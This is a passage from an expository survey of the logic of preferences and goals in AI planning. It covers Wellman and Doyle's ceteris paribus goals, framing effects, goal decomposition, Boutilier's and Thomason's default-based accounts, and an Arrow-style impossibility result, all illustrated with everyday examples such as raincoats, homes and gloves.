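A more serious problem is that an agent's goals can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle showed this with three propositions: "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "My dog has no fleas". Other things being equal, the speaker would rather stay out of the rain and would rather have a dog without fleas. He prefers wearing a raincoat in the rain and not wearing one otherwise.

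Using the three propositions as the attributes gives the result we would expect. Staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because wearing one is worse when he is out of the rain and better when he is in it.

Now suppose we replace the attribute "I am out in the rain" with two others, "I am wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain" and "I am not wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain". We keep the attribute about fleas. The table shows how the new attributes describe the four possibilities.

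| | Raincoat? | Raincoat and no rain? | No raincoat and no rain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat, in the rain | yes | no | no |
| No raincoat, in the rain | no | no | no |
| Raincoat, out of the rain | yes | yes | no |
| No raincoat, out of the rain | no | no | yes |

This framing is legitimate because each possibility still has its own description. To test whether wearing a raincoat is a goal, we compare outcomes that differ in the first column and match in the other two. Only the two outcomes in the rain meet this condition, and the speaker prefers the one with the raincoat, so wearing a raincoat is now a strict goal. The outcomes in which a raincoat is a nuisance no longer have a matching outcome to be compared with, so they cannot count against it.

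We can get the opposite result without changing the speaker's ranking of outcomes. If the extra attributes are "raincoat and rain" and "no raincoat and rain", the only matching outcomes are those out of the rain, so *not* wearing a raincoat becomes a strict goal.

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2 generalises the example. If neither *g* nor not-*g* is a strict goal under some framing, then either the agent is indifferent between them under every framing, or one framing makes *g* a strict goal and another makes not-*g* a strict goal. In the second case, the proposition guarantees such framings in which no attribute is completely determined by the others, so we can't rule them out for containing a superfluous attribute.

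The main objection to the ceteris paribus account is that if we can make either a proposition or its opposite a goal by choosing the attributes, the word "goal" seems to describe our choice as much as the agent's wishes.

Even if nobody would use the attributes in the table, ordinary attributes can have the same effect. Suppose the job seeker's four jobs have the following terms.

| | Weekly pay | Weekly hours | Hourly rate |
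|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | £800 | 20 | £40 |
| Job 2 | £800 | 40 | £20 |
| Job 3 | £400 | 20 | £20 |
| Job 4 | £400 | 40 | £10 |

If we describe the jobs by weekly pay and hours, short hours are a goal, as before. We could also describe them by hours and hourly rate, as many advertisements do. Then only jobs 2 and 3 match, since both pay £20 an hour. She prefers job 2, so long hours are a strict goal. If her employer asks her to work longer, she will say no if her weekly pay stays the same, but she may well say yes if her hourly rate does.

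Wellman and Doyle thought the problem was more limited. They wrote that a goal under an exact framing is a goal under every framing, which would mean that a change of framing could not remove a preference that holds in all combinations of the ordinary attributes. The job seeker is a counterexample. Weekly pay and hours form an exact framing because all four combinations occur. Short hours are a goal under this framing but not under the one that uses the hourly rate.

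A proposition is a goal under every framing only if it passes the every-member test. If some outcome outside the class is better than some outcome inside it, we can choose attributes on which those two outcomes match and no others do, and the proposition is not a goal under that framing. For the job seeker, high pay passes the every-member test and short hours do not. So the ceteris paribus rule can express more than the every-member rule only because it relies on a particular choice of attributes.

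### Can better attributes solve the problem?

Wellman and Doyle suggested several ways to restate a preference that reverses with circumstances, but did not work them out in detail. One is to build the condition into the goal, so the speaker's goal could be "I am out of the rain or wearing a raincoat", which is false only when he is in the rain without one. A second goal, "I am in the rain or not wearing a raincoat", covers his dislike of raincoats when he doesn't need one. He meets both goals by wearing a raincoat exactly when he is in the rain. This works if he knows all the exceptions in advance, but each exception makes the goals longer, for example if a raincoat is also unpleasant in hot weather or useless once torn.

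Another option is to look for a more fundamental attribute. The speaker wants a raincoat to stay dry, so "I am dry" may express his preference better. Wellman and Doyle cited the decision analyst Ralph Keeney for this approach. It also helps us choose between the two descriptions of the four jobs. If the job seeker cares about money and free time for their own sake, and about the hourly rate only because it affects them, we should describe the jobs by weekly pay and hours, and under that description short hours are a goal.

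But it is not always clear which attributes are fundamental. Someone in a swimming pool does not want to be dry, and a worker who finds a low hourly rate insulting cares about the rate itself. Fundamental goals are also less direct guides to action. The goal "I am dry" gives the speaker a reason to wear a raincoat only if he also believes that raincoats keep people dry, so some of the information in his original preference is now in a belief about causes.

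He can also state the preference conditionally: "When I am out in the rain, I prefer to wear a raincoat." Formally, we discard the outcomes in which he is not in the rain and apply the definition to the rest. This is closest to how people talk, and it removes the reversal without contrived attributes. The choice of framing still matters, however. If he cares more about his dog's fleas than about getting wet, a framing that matches "raincoat, dog with fleas" with "no raincoat, dog without fleas" could reverse his preference.

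An unstated condition can also change which preferences hold. Doyle and Wellman proved that whenever an agent does not prefer *p* to *q*, even weakly, there is a restricted set of outcomes within which the agent strictly prefers *q* to *p*. The restricted set may be the outcomes the agent believes to be possible. Doyle and colleagues pointed out that the sentences that count as desires can change when an agent's knowledge changes. Someone who is certain he will be in the rain all week has the goal of wearing a raincoat. If the forecast improves, he no longer has that goal, although his ranking of outcomes has not changed. So beliefs can affect ceteris paribus preferences too, even though the definition contains no probabilities.

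The most plausible response to the objection is to accept that a statement such as "I prefer short hours" is incomplete until we know what stays constant. In conversation, we can often tell from the context. An employer who asks about longer hours will usually say whether the weekly pay or the hourly rate would stay the same. The difficulty remains for anyone who lacks that context, such as an adviser reading a client's questionnaire or a programmer writing goals for a planner.

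### Preferential independence

Decision analysts had faced much the same issue in multiattribute utility theory. They call an attribute preferentially independent of the others if the agent ranks its values the same way whatever fixed values the other attributes take. The job seeker's preference for high pay is independent of hours in this sense, whereas the speaker's preference for a raincoat depends on whether it is raining.

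Wellman and Doyle described their definition of a goal as a form of preferential independence. The usual definition of preferential independence is slightly stricter, because it rules out a strict preference in some circumstances and indifference in others. Someone who wants a garden unless she lives next to a park, in which case she doesn't care, has a garden as a goal, but her preference does not meet the usual definition.

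Analysts also use utility independence, which requires the agent to rank *gambles* over an attribute in the same way whatever the fixed values of the other attributes. This is normally a stronger requirement than preferential independence, but Doyle and Wellman noted that the two are equivalent when the attribute has only two values. For example, gambles between a garden and no garden can differ only in the probability of getting the garden, so anyone who prefers a garden will prefer the gamble with the higher probability.

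When independence fails, an analyst can look for new attributes that restore it, much as Wellman and Doyle replaced the raincoat with being dry. But independence does not always determine which attributes to use. Suppose the job seeker is willing to work an extra hour for anything over £10, and consider only jobs that pay more than that per hour. If we describe them by weekly pay and hours, she prefers higher pay whatever the hours and shorter hours whatever the pay. If we describe them by hourly rate and hours, she prefers a higher rate whatever the hours and longer hours whatever the rate. Both descriptions satisfy preferential independence, but short hours are a goal under the first and long hours under the second.

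## What follows from a set of generic preferences

Someone who states a few general preferences has usually committed herself to others she hasn't mentioned. To work out which, we first have to settle how to describe the outcomes, because a different description can change what she prefers. Suppose a buyer describes homes by yes-or-no features, such as having a garden, being near a station or having parking, and every combination of features is possible. Below, "*p* over *q*" means a weak preference for *p* over *q*, other things being equal.

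### Valid rules

If the buyer prefers a garden to parking, she would also rather do without parking than without a garden. Both statements compare homes that have a garden and no parking with homes that have parking and no garden, so they are true in the same circumstances. In general, preferring *p* to *q* implies preferring not-*q* to not-*p*, a rule called contraposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule was a theorem in Sören Halldén's 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"*, the usual starting point for the logical study of preference.

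Another rule, which Doyle and colleagues called amalgamation, allows reasoning by cases. Suppose the buyer prefers a garden to parking among homes near a station, and also among homes that are not near one. Then she prefers a garden to parking among all homes. The conclusion applies to two homes only if they match in every feature except the garden and the parking, so either both are near a station or neither is, and one of the premises covers them.

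The cases must have nothing to do with the classes we are comparing. Otherwise we could prove that the buyer prefers parking to no parking, whatever she thinks of it, by taking "the home has parking" and "the home has no parking" as the cases. Neither case contains both kinds of home, so there is nothing to compare and the premise for each case is trivially true.

Refinement works in the opposite direction, adding an unrelated condition to both sides of a preference. If the buyer prefers a garden to parking, she prefers a garden near a station to parking near a station. The original preference already covers this comparison, because both homes are near a station and match in their remaining features. Together, amalgamation and refinement have the same effect as von Wright's principle of amplification. Refinement preserves only weak preference, because a strict preference can become indifference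 in some circumstances.

The added condition must also fix the value of every feature it mentions. "Near a station and on a quiet street" does this, but "near a station or on a quiet street" doesn't. Consider these two homes:

- a garden, no parking, near a station, on a noisy street;
- parking, no garden, near a station, on a quiet street.

One home has a garden and is near a station, but its street is noisy. Another has parking and a quiet street. Both meet the condition "a station or a quiet street", so the statement "a garden with a station or a quiet street, over parking with a station or a quiet street" compares them. A buyer may well like the second home better, even though she prefers gardens to parking when the streets are alike.

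She can still say, "If a home is near a station or on a quiet street, I prefer a garden to parking." This conditional preference follows from her general one because it holds the station and the street constant. Doyle and colleagues proved that "*p* and *r* over *q* and *r*" implies "given *r*, *p* over *q*" when *r* is unrelated to *p* and *q*, and used a countermodel to show that the converse fails. The two forms sound alike in English, so a program that translates a client's remarks could easily pick the wrong one.

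Transitivity holds between simple statements about separate features. Suppose the buyer prefers a garden to a nearby station, and a nearby station to parking. To show that she prefers a garden to parking, we have to compare homes that either both have a nearby station or both lack one.

- If both homes are near a station, then garden and station is at least as good as garden and parking, because she prefers a station to parking. Garden and parking is at least as good as station and parking, because she prefers a garden to a station.
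- If neither home is near a station, then a garden alone is at least as good as a station alone, which is at least as good as parking alone.

In both cases the home with the garden comes out at least as good as the home with parking.

A similar argument shows that anything the buyer prefers to a goal is itself a goal. Suppose that being near a station is a goal and that she prefers a garden to a station. Then having both is at least as good as having only the garden, which is at least as good as having only the station, which is at least as good as having neither. In this ranking of all four combinations, a garden improves a home whether or not there is a station nearby, so a garden is also a goal, even though she never said so.

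### Where transitivity fails

Doyle and colleagues also showed that transitivity does not hold in general. Their countermodel uses a middle term that is always true, such as "the home has a garden or it doesn't". Every home satisfies this term, so comparing it with any other class leaves nothing to check. "Parking over the middle term" and "the middle term over no parking" are therefore both trivially true. If transitivity held, the buyer would have to prefer parking to no parking and, by the same argument, no parking to parking.

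More ordinary middle terms cause the same problem. "A labrador over a dog" and "a dog over a poodle" are both trivially true, because in each case one class contains the other. But nobody would conclude from them that every dog owner likes labradors at least as much as poodles. Doyle and Wellman gave a version with only two outcomes, in which the middle term is an empty class.

These examples show a small gap in the 1991 rule for simple statements. Doyle and colleagues let the middle term take any form as long as it shares no features with the other two. But a sentence that is always true shares no features with anything, so the rule must also require that the middle term could be either true or false.

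Transitivity can fail even when every statement has something to compare. Take a buyer who needs a car only when she lives far from a station. She ranks five kinds of home as follows, from best to worst:

1. garden and station
2. garden and parking
3. parking only
4. garden only
5. parking and station

Suppose the middle term is "near a station, with a garden or parking". Then "a garden over the middle term" is true, because it compares homes 2 and 4 with home 5. "The middle term over parking" is also true, because it compares home 1 with homes 2 and 3. But "a garden over parking" is false, because away from a station she would rather have parking. The middle term depends on all three features, so neither premise holds nearness to a station constant, while the conclusion does. Doyle and colleagues mentioned a middle term of this form as a less trivial example.

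Anyone who chains general preferences together has to check what each one holds constant. A program that only stores "better than" links and follows them will sometimes draw false conclusions.

### Goals that do not split into parts

If two simple goals are unrelated, we can combine them into new goals. Suppose a garden and a nearby station are both goals when choosing a home. Then having both is a goal, because losing either one never makes a home better. Having at least one is also a goal, because any home with one of them is at least as good as an otherwise identical home with neither.

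Planning programs often have to break a goal into subgoals, though the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves. To achieve "*p* and *q*", a planner works on *p* and *q* separately. To achieve "*p* or *q*", it chooses one and works on that. AI researchers call this AND/OR search.

A pair of gloves is a simple example. Someone might rank the possibilities like this, from best to worst:

1. both gloves
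2. no gloves
3. the left glove only
4. the right glove only

Suppose someone would rather have both gloves than none, and none than only one. Having both is a goal, since it is better than each of the alternatives. Having the left glove is not a goal, because it is an improvement only if he already has the right one, and the same reasoning applies to the right glove. Doyle and colleagues used this ranking, with letters instead of gloves, to show that *p* need not be a goal when "*p* and *q*" is.

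Splitting an "or" goal into separate goals can also go wrong. Suppose someone wants a dog or a cat, but not both, because they would fight. Any pet is better than none, so "a dog or a cat" is a goal. But if she already has one, getting the other makes things worse, so neither animal is a goal by itself. A planner that recorded them as two separate goals might try to get both.

How much this matters depends on the chance of completing the pair. Suppose both gloves are worth 10, no gloves 6 and the left glove alone 3. If the shopper buys the left glove first and has a probability *x* of finding the right one, his expected utility is 10*x* + 3(1 − *x*). This exceeds 6 only if *x* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A planner that treats the left glove as desirable in itself would buy it even with no chance of finding the right one.

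One defence of planners is that a subgoal isn't meant to be something the agent wants for its own sake. Wellman and Doyle themselves pointed out that goals in planning systems both express what is desirable and commit the system to pursuing it. A shopper can sensibly intend to find a left glove without having a general preference for left gloves. This defence works if the program records why it adopted the subgoal and drops it when the rest of the plan fails, but not if it stores the subgoal alongside the original goals and later trades it off against them.

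Doyle and Wellman still saw a use for programs that split goals. They remarked that it is reasonable to start with the tallest and the smartest Patagonians when looking for the tallest, smartest ones. But they warned that an invalid step may lead a program to make choices that conflict with its stated preferences, or to bring in new assumptions that change those preferences. A designer can sometimes make the assumption explicit instead, for example by stating that each part of a goal is worth having whether or not the other is present. This would be reasonable for a garden and a station, but false for the gloves.

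### How much a list of goals settles

Wellman and Doyle also asked what we can conclude about individual outcomes from a list of goals. They defined a goal-preference order, under which outcome *x* ranks at least as high as outcome *y* when two conditions hold:

- *x* meets every goal that *y* meets;
- *x* and *y* are the same in everything that the goals don't cover.

They proved that, if every combination of attributes is possible, this order contains exactly the comparisons that hold in every preference order compatible with the goals. In one half of the proof, home *x* meets every goal that home *y* meets. We can then turn *y* into *x* by adding the missing features one at a time, and no addition makes the home worse. In the other half, *y* meets some goal that *x* misses. We can then score homes by giving that goal more points than all the others together. This scoring respects every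 goal but puts *y* above *x*, so the goals alone can't establish that *x* is at least as good. If *x* and *y* differ in something outside the goals, we can give *y* a large bonus for that instead.

Without the condition that every combination is possible, these preferences may leave some outcomes unranked. Doyle and Wellman described a population with five body types: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Preferring taller to shorter and thinner to fatter, other things being equal, doesn't rank the last type against the others. A tall, trim person is both taller and thinner than a short, fat one, but each preference only compares people who match on the other attribute, and nobody else in the population is short or fat. We could link the last type to the others by adding an imaginary type, such as short and trim.

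If *n* independent goals cover everything the agent cares about, there are 2ⁿ outcomes and 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs of different outcomes. For each goal, both outcomes in a ranked pair may meet it, both may miss it, or only the better one may meet it. That gives 3ⁿ combinations. The two outcomes are identical in 2ⁿ of these, so the goals rank 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs.

| Goals | Outcomes | Pairs of outcomes | Pairs ranked | Share |
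|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 550 billion | about 3.5 billion | 0.6% |

With many goals, each additional one cuts the share by about a quarter.

The unranked pairs are trade-offs, in which each outcome meets a goal that the other misses. If a home buyer's goals are a garden, a station and parking, nine pairs are unranked. Three compare homes with one feature each, such as a garden against a station, three compare homes with two features each, and three compare a home with one feature to a home with the other two. Meeting more goals does not by itself make an outcome rank higher. With ten goals, a home that meets nine does not rank above a home that meets only the tenth.

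The every-member rule would have made those two homes tie. The goal-preference order leaves the question open, so the buyer can answer it later.

A few more preferences can settle many of the open pairs. Suppose the buyer adds that she prefers a garden to a station and a station to parking. These two comparisons settle eight of the nine open pairs. For example, garden and parking now ranks above station alone, because it is at least as good as station and parking, which is at least as good as station alone. The only pair still open is garden alone versus station and parking.

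Features that the goals don't cover reduce the share of pairs that are ranked. If homes also come at ten different prices, there are 80 outcomes and 3,160 pairs. The three goals can rank two homes only if their prices are the same, which leaves 190 ranked pairs, or 6 per cent. A home with all three features and a home with none are unranked if their prices differ by even a pound. If the buyer adds that she prefers lower prices, other things being equal, the number of ranked pairs rises to 1,405, or 44 per cent.

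For simple goals, a program can test whether one outcome must be better than another by comparing two lists. Preferences that depend on circumstances make this much harder. Researchers often represent them with a CP-net, a graph that records which value of each feature the agent prefers, given the values of the features that preference depends on. *CP-nets* (2011) proves that one outcome must be better than another exactly when a chain of improving changes, each to a single feature, leads from the worse outcome to the better one. Finding the chain resembles finding a plan, and a feature may have to change and later change back. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but fast methods exist when all the features are yes-or-no and the graph is a tree.

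If features can depend on one another in a circle, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, and showed that checking whether such statements are consistent is equally hard. So even when someone's statements fully determine what follows from them, computing it may be impractical.

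### A goal can lower expected utility

Even when an agent has a clear goal, achieving it may be a bad idea. Suppose someone would rather have a car than not, whether or not she is in debt. The table gives her utilities.

| | No debt | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 3 |
| No car | 8 | 1 |

Having a car is a strict goal because it adds 2 to her utility whether or not she is in debt. But buying one would raise her chance of being in debt from 0.1 to 0.7. The expected utility of buying the car is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, and the expected utility of not buying it is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, so she should not buy it.

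There is no contradiction here, because her preference for a car compares outcomes in which her debts are the same, and the purchase changes her debts. Wellman and Doyle pointed out that a goal can have bad consequences through its connections with other attributes. If a relative offered to give her the car and pay its running costs, her chance of debt would stay the same and she should accept. Acting on the goal would therefore be right for the gift but wrong for the purchase. An adviser can't tell from the statement "I'd like a car" which kind of offer she is facing, and so needs to know what the act would cause.

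### Are the gaps a defect?

Wellman and Doyle concluded that the incompleteness of the goal-preference order shows formally that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. They are right about action. A buyer's three goals don't settle the choice between a home with a garden and a home with a station and parking, so a planner in her position needs another way to decide.

But if we treat the order as a record of what the buyer has said, the gaps are accurate. Any method that filled them without further information would attribute views to her that she might reject. Counting goals, for example, would favour the station and parking. A buyer with small children might find that absurd without contradicting anything she had told the adviser.

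Even an accurate record of her statements can represent her preferences poorly. In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues noted that a ranking may have gaps because the person is still answering questions or because she regards some options as incomparable. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* similarly distinguishes incomplete preferences from complete preferences about which we lack information. Wellman and Doyle assumed that the agent has a complete ranking, so on their account every gap is missing information. Doyle and colleagues dropped that assumption later the same year, which allows for both kinds of gap.

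The inference rules are the same in either case, but an adviser should respond differently. If the buyer knows which home she prefers and hasn't said, the adviser only has to ask. If she has no view, pressing her for an answer may produce an arbitrary one. A small change to one option can help to show whether she has no view or considers the two homes exactly equal. If she considers them equal, taking £100 off the price of one should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she probably hasn't compared the garden with the station and parking.

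Watching what the buyer chooses is a less reliable test. When preferences are complete, we can infer that the option a person chose was at least as good to her as the ones she turned down. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) explains that this inference fails when preferences may be incomplete. We can then conclude only that she did not strictly prefer any of the other options, because we can't distinguish a definite preference from a random pick from choices alone. Suppose the buyer takes the home with the garden because the estate agent showed it to her first. If a program learns from her choice and records "a garden over a station and parking", it attributes to her a preference she never had.

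## Preferences that hold normally and allow exceptions

A walker says she prefers not to carry an umbrella, then adds that if it rains she prefers to carry one. Most listeners would accept both remarks, but the remarks contradict each other if both express strict preferences with other things held equal. The ceteris paribus rule allows no reversals, so her general remark implies that even in the rain, having no umbrella is at least as good as having one, while her remark about rain implies that it is worse.

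She could remove the contradiction by saying, "If it's dry, I prefer not to carry an umbrella." But, as with the raincoat, she would then have to know all the exceptions in advance. People usually state the general preference and deal with exceptions as they come up. AI researchers had already studied beliefs that work this way. "Birds fly" is a useful rule even though penguins don't, and anyone who learns that a bird is a penguin drops the conclusion that it flies. Researchers call a rule that we follow unless we learn of an exception a default. In the 1990s several of them applied the same methods to preferences.

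### The best outcomes under a condition

Craig Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, proposed a logic in which both of the walker's remarks can be true. In this logic, "if *A*, then ideally *B*" is true when *B* holds in all of the best outcomes in which *A* holds. Suppose the walker ranks the four possibilities like this, from best to worst:

1. dry, no umbrella
2. rain, umbrella
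3. dry, umbrella
4. rain, no umbrella

The best outcome of all has no umbrella, so her general remark is true. The best outcome with rain has an umbrella, so her remark about rain is also true. Exceptions can also have exceptions. Someone may prefer coffee to tea, but prefer tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while. Late at night, the same person may prefer coffee despite the wait.

The two remarks about umbrellas together imply that the walker prefers dry weather. If one of the best outcomes overall were rainy, it would also be one of the best rainy outcomes and so include an umbrella, but none of the best outcomes overall includes one. This conclusion suits most walkers, but a gardener hoping for rain could sincerely make the same two remarks, meaning only that umbrellas are a nuisance on most days.

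### Goals from preferences and expectations

The ranking alone does not determine what the walker should do under a cloudy sky. The best cloudy outcome is one in which it stays dry and she has no umbrella, but she can't control the weather. Boutilier therefore added another ranking, which orders outcomes by how normal they are. "If *A*, then normally *B*" is true when *B* holds in all the most normal outcomes in which *A* holds.

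An agent then derives its goals by using the facts it knows to work out what to expect, and looking for the best outcomes that fit those expectations. If cloud normally brings rain, the walker expects rain. In the best rainy outcome she has an umbrella, so her goal is to take one. If she learns that it will stay dry, her goal becomes to leave the umbrella at home.

The agent should treat as fixed only what it can't influence. Boutilier's example is a robot that prepares an office before its owner arrives. On rainy days the owner likes tea and a high thermostat setting, and on other days coffee and a low one. Suppose the sky is overcast, which normally means rain, and the thermostat is low. The robot treats only the expected rain as fixed, so it makes tea and turns up the thermostat. If it also treated the low setting as fixed, it would consider only outcomes with a low setting and leave the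 thermostat alone.

Acting on expectations as if they were certain can be dangerous. Boutilier described someone who can save five minutes by running across a freeway. He would normally cross safely, so he expects to, and the best outcome consistent with that expectation is arriving early. Under the logic, he should therefore run. The logic doesn't account for the chance of an accident, however bad the accident would be.

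Boutilier calculated that the expected utility of following the derived goals is at most ε × Δ below that of the best available action, where ε is the greatest probability that the agent's expectations are wrong and Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose arriving early is worth 1, arriving on time 0 and being hit by a car −10,000, so that Δ is 10,001. If the crossing is safe 99 times in 100, running has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01, and using the crosswalk has an expected utility of 0. Running is only worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below about one in 10,000. The method therefore works well when defaults are very reliable or mistakes do little harm.

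### When the best outcome is out of reach

A conditional preference in this logic describes only the best outcomes that meet its condition, but the agent is often in one of the others. Suppose a factory robot is instructed to paint any blemished part, and it has one that is going to a particular warehouse. The best outcomes with a blemished part may all involve other destinations, so the instruction doesn't strictly apply to this part. The robot can't rule out that its owner would rather leave parts for that warehouse unpainted. Any new fact, even an irrelevant one, can block a conclusion in this way.

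Boutilier filled the gap with System Z, a method that Judea Pearl had developed for default beliefs. It assumes that every outcome is as good as the stated preferences allow. For the walker's two remarks, this gives three levels:

- dry with no umbrella, which respects both remarks;
- rain with an umbrella and dry with an umbrella, which go against only the general remark;
- rain with no umbrella, which goes against the more specific remark about rain.

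No stated preference involves the day of the week, so rainy Tuesdays rank the same as other rainy days, and the walker still takes her umbrella. Likewise, the factory robot paints the part wherever that part is going.

But System Z also ties some outcomes that the speaker might want to separate. Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* uses a puzzle about a woman called Arabella, who ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. When Arabella doesn't buy the ticket, the logic correctly implies that she shouldn't call, which is the best she can do now. But System Z ranks turning up without calling equal to not visiting at all, because nobody has said which is worse.

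The ties are harder to defend when preferences are unrelated. If a buyer prefers homes with a garden and homes with parking, a home with only a garden ties with a home that has neither, because once a home fails to meet one preference, the other no longer counts. With ten such preferences, a home that meets nine ties with a home that meets none. The ceteris paribus rule handles this case better, because it ranks the home with only a garden above the home with neither. Boutilier mentioned methods that count how many preferences an outcome violates. These would also rank the home with a garden higher, but they treat a garden and parking as equally important.

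*A Preference-Based Approach to Default Reasoning* applies "other things being equal" to default beliefs. If birds normally fly, outcomes in which they fly are less exceptional than otherwise similar outcomes in which they don't. So a red bird is also presumed to fly, since its colour makes no difference. An exception to one default does not cancel the others.

### Degrees of desire

The walker's two remarks don't indicate how much she minds carrying an umbrella or getting wet. In *Qualitative Decision Theory*, Sek-Wah Tan and Pearl (1994) added this information to conditional desires, using statements of the form "if β, I desire α by ε degrees". The walker might desire by one degree to have no umbrella and, if it rains, desire by three degrees to have one. The agent can then answer questions such as whether she would prefer one option to another in given circumstances.

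More specific desires override more general ones. Rainy days are a special case of days, so the walker's desire for an umbrella takes precedence when it rains. This rule refined the account in Tan and Pearl's *Specification and Evaluation of Preferences for Planning under Uncertainty*, from the same year. The revised framework can also take account of surprising outcomes with extreme values, such as the accident on the freeway.

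Specificity can't settle every conflict. Suppose the walker also cycles, and prefers to have no umbrella when she does. If she cycles in the rain, this preference conflicts with her preference for an umbrella when it rains. Neither condition is a special case of the other, since she sometimes cycles when it is dry and sometimes walks when it rains. She has to say which preference matters more or add a third that covers cycling in the rain.

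Boutilier assumed that outcomes the speaker hasn't mentioned are as good as possible. According to him, Tan and Pearl argued that they should count as neutral instead. He replied that his ranking has no neutral point, since an outcome can only be better or worse than another. He also thought that any other assumption would restrict the agent for no reason. Suppose the factory robot has to move some equipment before it can paint the part, and could put the equipment in any of three places. If the robot assumed that one place was worse, it would avoid that place although nobody had asked it to. This is a good argument when the agent only has to carry out an instruction, but it is weaker when the speaker may never have thought of an outcome, such as paint dripping on the equipment.

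### Desires as defaults

The planning programs of the time took their goals as given, but people often change their goals while they plan. Someone working out the details of a long-awaited holiday may drop some of the stops after finding that the trip costs too much and involves too much travelling. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010), a revised version of a paper from 2000, set out a logic for planning in which goals can change.

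Thomason distinguished wishes, which are prima facie desires, from wants, which are all-things-considered desires. A wish carries some weight by itself but may be impossible to fulfil or may conflict with other wishes. For example, someone may wish to take a long holiday and to save money when she can't do both. The wishes that remain after these problems are resolved become wants, which are the goals the planner tries to achieve.

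He represented both beliefs and wishes as defaults of the form "if *A*, then *C*". If the agent has already concluded *A*, and *C* doesn't contradict its other conclusions, it adds *C*. When no further default applies, the agent's set of conclusions is called an extension. If defaults conflict, applying them in different orders can produce different extensions, each consistent.

His main example is a hiker who has these beliefs and wishes:

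- he believes that it will rain, and that if it rains he will get wet;
- even if it rains, he would like not to get wet;
- if he gets wet, he would like to change into dry clothes;
- he believes that to change he must go home, which means two extra hours of walking;
- he would like not to walk for two extra hours.

His belief that he will get wet conflicts with his wish not to. In Thomason's logic, belief defaults take priority over desire defaults, so the hiker concludes that he will get wet. The opposite priority would be wishful thinking. Once he is wet, his wish for dry clothes conflicts with his wish to avoid the extra walk, so he can plan either to walk home and change or to hike on in wet clothes.

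Giving beliefs priority doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose someone wants a decaf coffee and believes that she can have one only if the café serves it. She has no belief about whether it does, so nothing contradicts her wish. In this logic, she can conclude that she will have a decaf, and therefore that the café serves it.

Thomason's solution was to check each plan without the wishes. The agent first builds an extension from its beliefs and wishes together, which describes how it would like things to turn out. It then adds a sequence of actions. The plan is acceptable only if everything in the description follows from the agent's beliefs and those actions alone. If the customer believes that the café has coffee, and that any café with coffee has decaf, ordering a decaf passes the test. If she has no idea what the café serves, the plan fails, because she can't show that ordering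 a decaf will get her one.

This makes the logic a careful way to generate goals, but it leaves several decisions to the agent. It doesn't choose between the hiker's two plans, which Thomason thought required comparing their disadvantages. It also doesn't account for risk, because it excludes possibilities that conflict with the agent's beliefs, such as the freeway accident. If two plans differ because the agent's *beliefs* conflict, Thomason warned against choosing the one with the better outcome, since it may rest on a false belief.

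The logic doesn't resolve the conflict between the walker's two remarks either. When she believes it will rain, her general wish to have no umbrella and her wish to have one in the rain both apply. Each leads to its own extension, and the definitions give the more specific wish no priority. A designer would have to add a priority order among desires, much as the philosopher John Horty does among defaults in his account of reasons.

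### The limits of a general rule for conflicts

In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) argued that any single rule for settling all such conflicts, including new ones, must have a serious flaw. They were writing about default beliefs, and they treated each default, or each general principle such as "prefer the more specific rule", as a criterion that ranks possible sets of conclusions. A general rule has to combine these rankings into one, much as an election combines the rankings of voters, so they could adapt a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

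They proposed five conditions for a reasonable rule:

- Collective rationality: the rule accepts any transitive rankings, even ones with gaps, and produces a transitive ranking.
- The Pareto principle: if at least one criterion ranks *x* above *y*, and none ranks *y* above *x*, then *x* ranks above *y* overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
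- No dictator: no single criterion always gets its way whatever the others are.
- Conflict resolution: if any criterion compares *x* and *y*, the overall ranking compares them too, even if only as equals.

No aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more candidates. Doyle and Wellman also showed that default rules are expressive enough to cause this problem. They constructed six default rules that together produce every strict ranking of three candidates, so Arrow's argument still applies.

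Majority voting shows how a natural rule can fail. The theorem concerns rankings in general, so we can apply it to desires as well as beliefs. Suppose the walker can take a raincoat, an umbrella or nothing, and has three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having little to carry | nothing | raincoat | umbrella |
| Staying dry | raincoat | umbrella | nothing |
| Staying cool | umbrella | nothing | raincoat |

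Two of the three criteria favour taking nothing over the raincoat, two favour the raincoat over the umbrella, and two favour the umbrella over taking nothing. These majority preferences form a cycle, which violates collective rationality.

If a rule satisfies collective rationality, the Pareto principle and independence, then a single criterion determines the result wherever the rule resolves all the conflicts among a set of candidates. In practice, this means ranking the criteria by priority and using each one only to break ties left by those above it. Such a rule is consistent but rigid. If staying dry comes first, the walker will wear a raincoat on a sweltering day to avoid a few drops of rain, even if leaving it at home is far better on every other criterion. Doyle and Wellman also pointed out that a designer has to fit each new criterion into the existing order, and so has to anticipate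 the conflicts that the rule was meant to settle.

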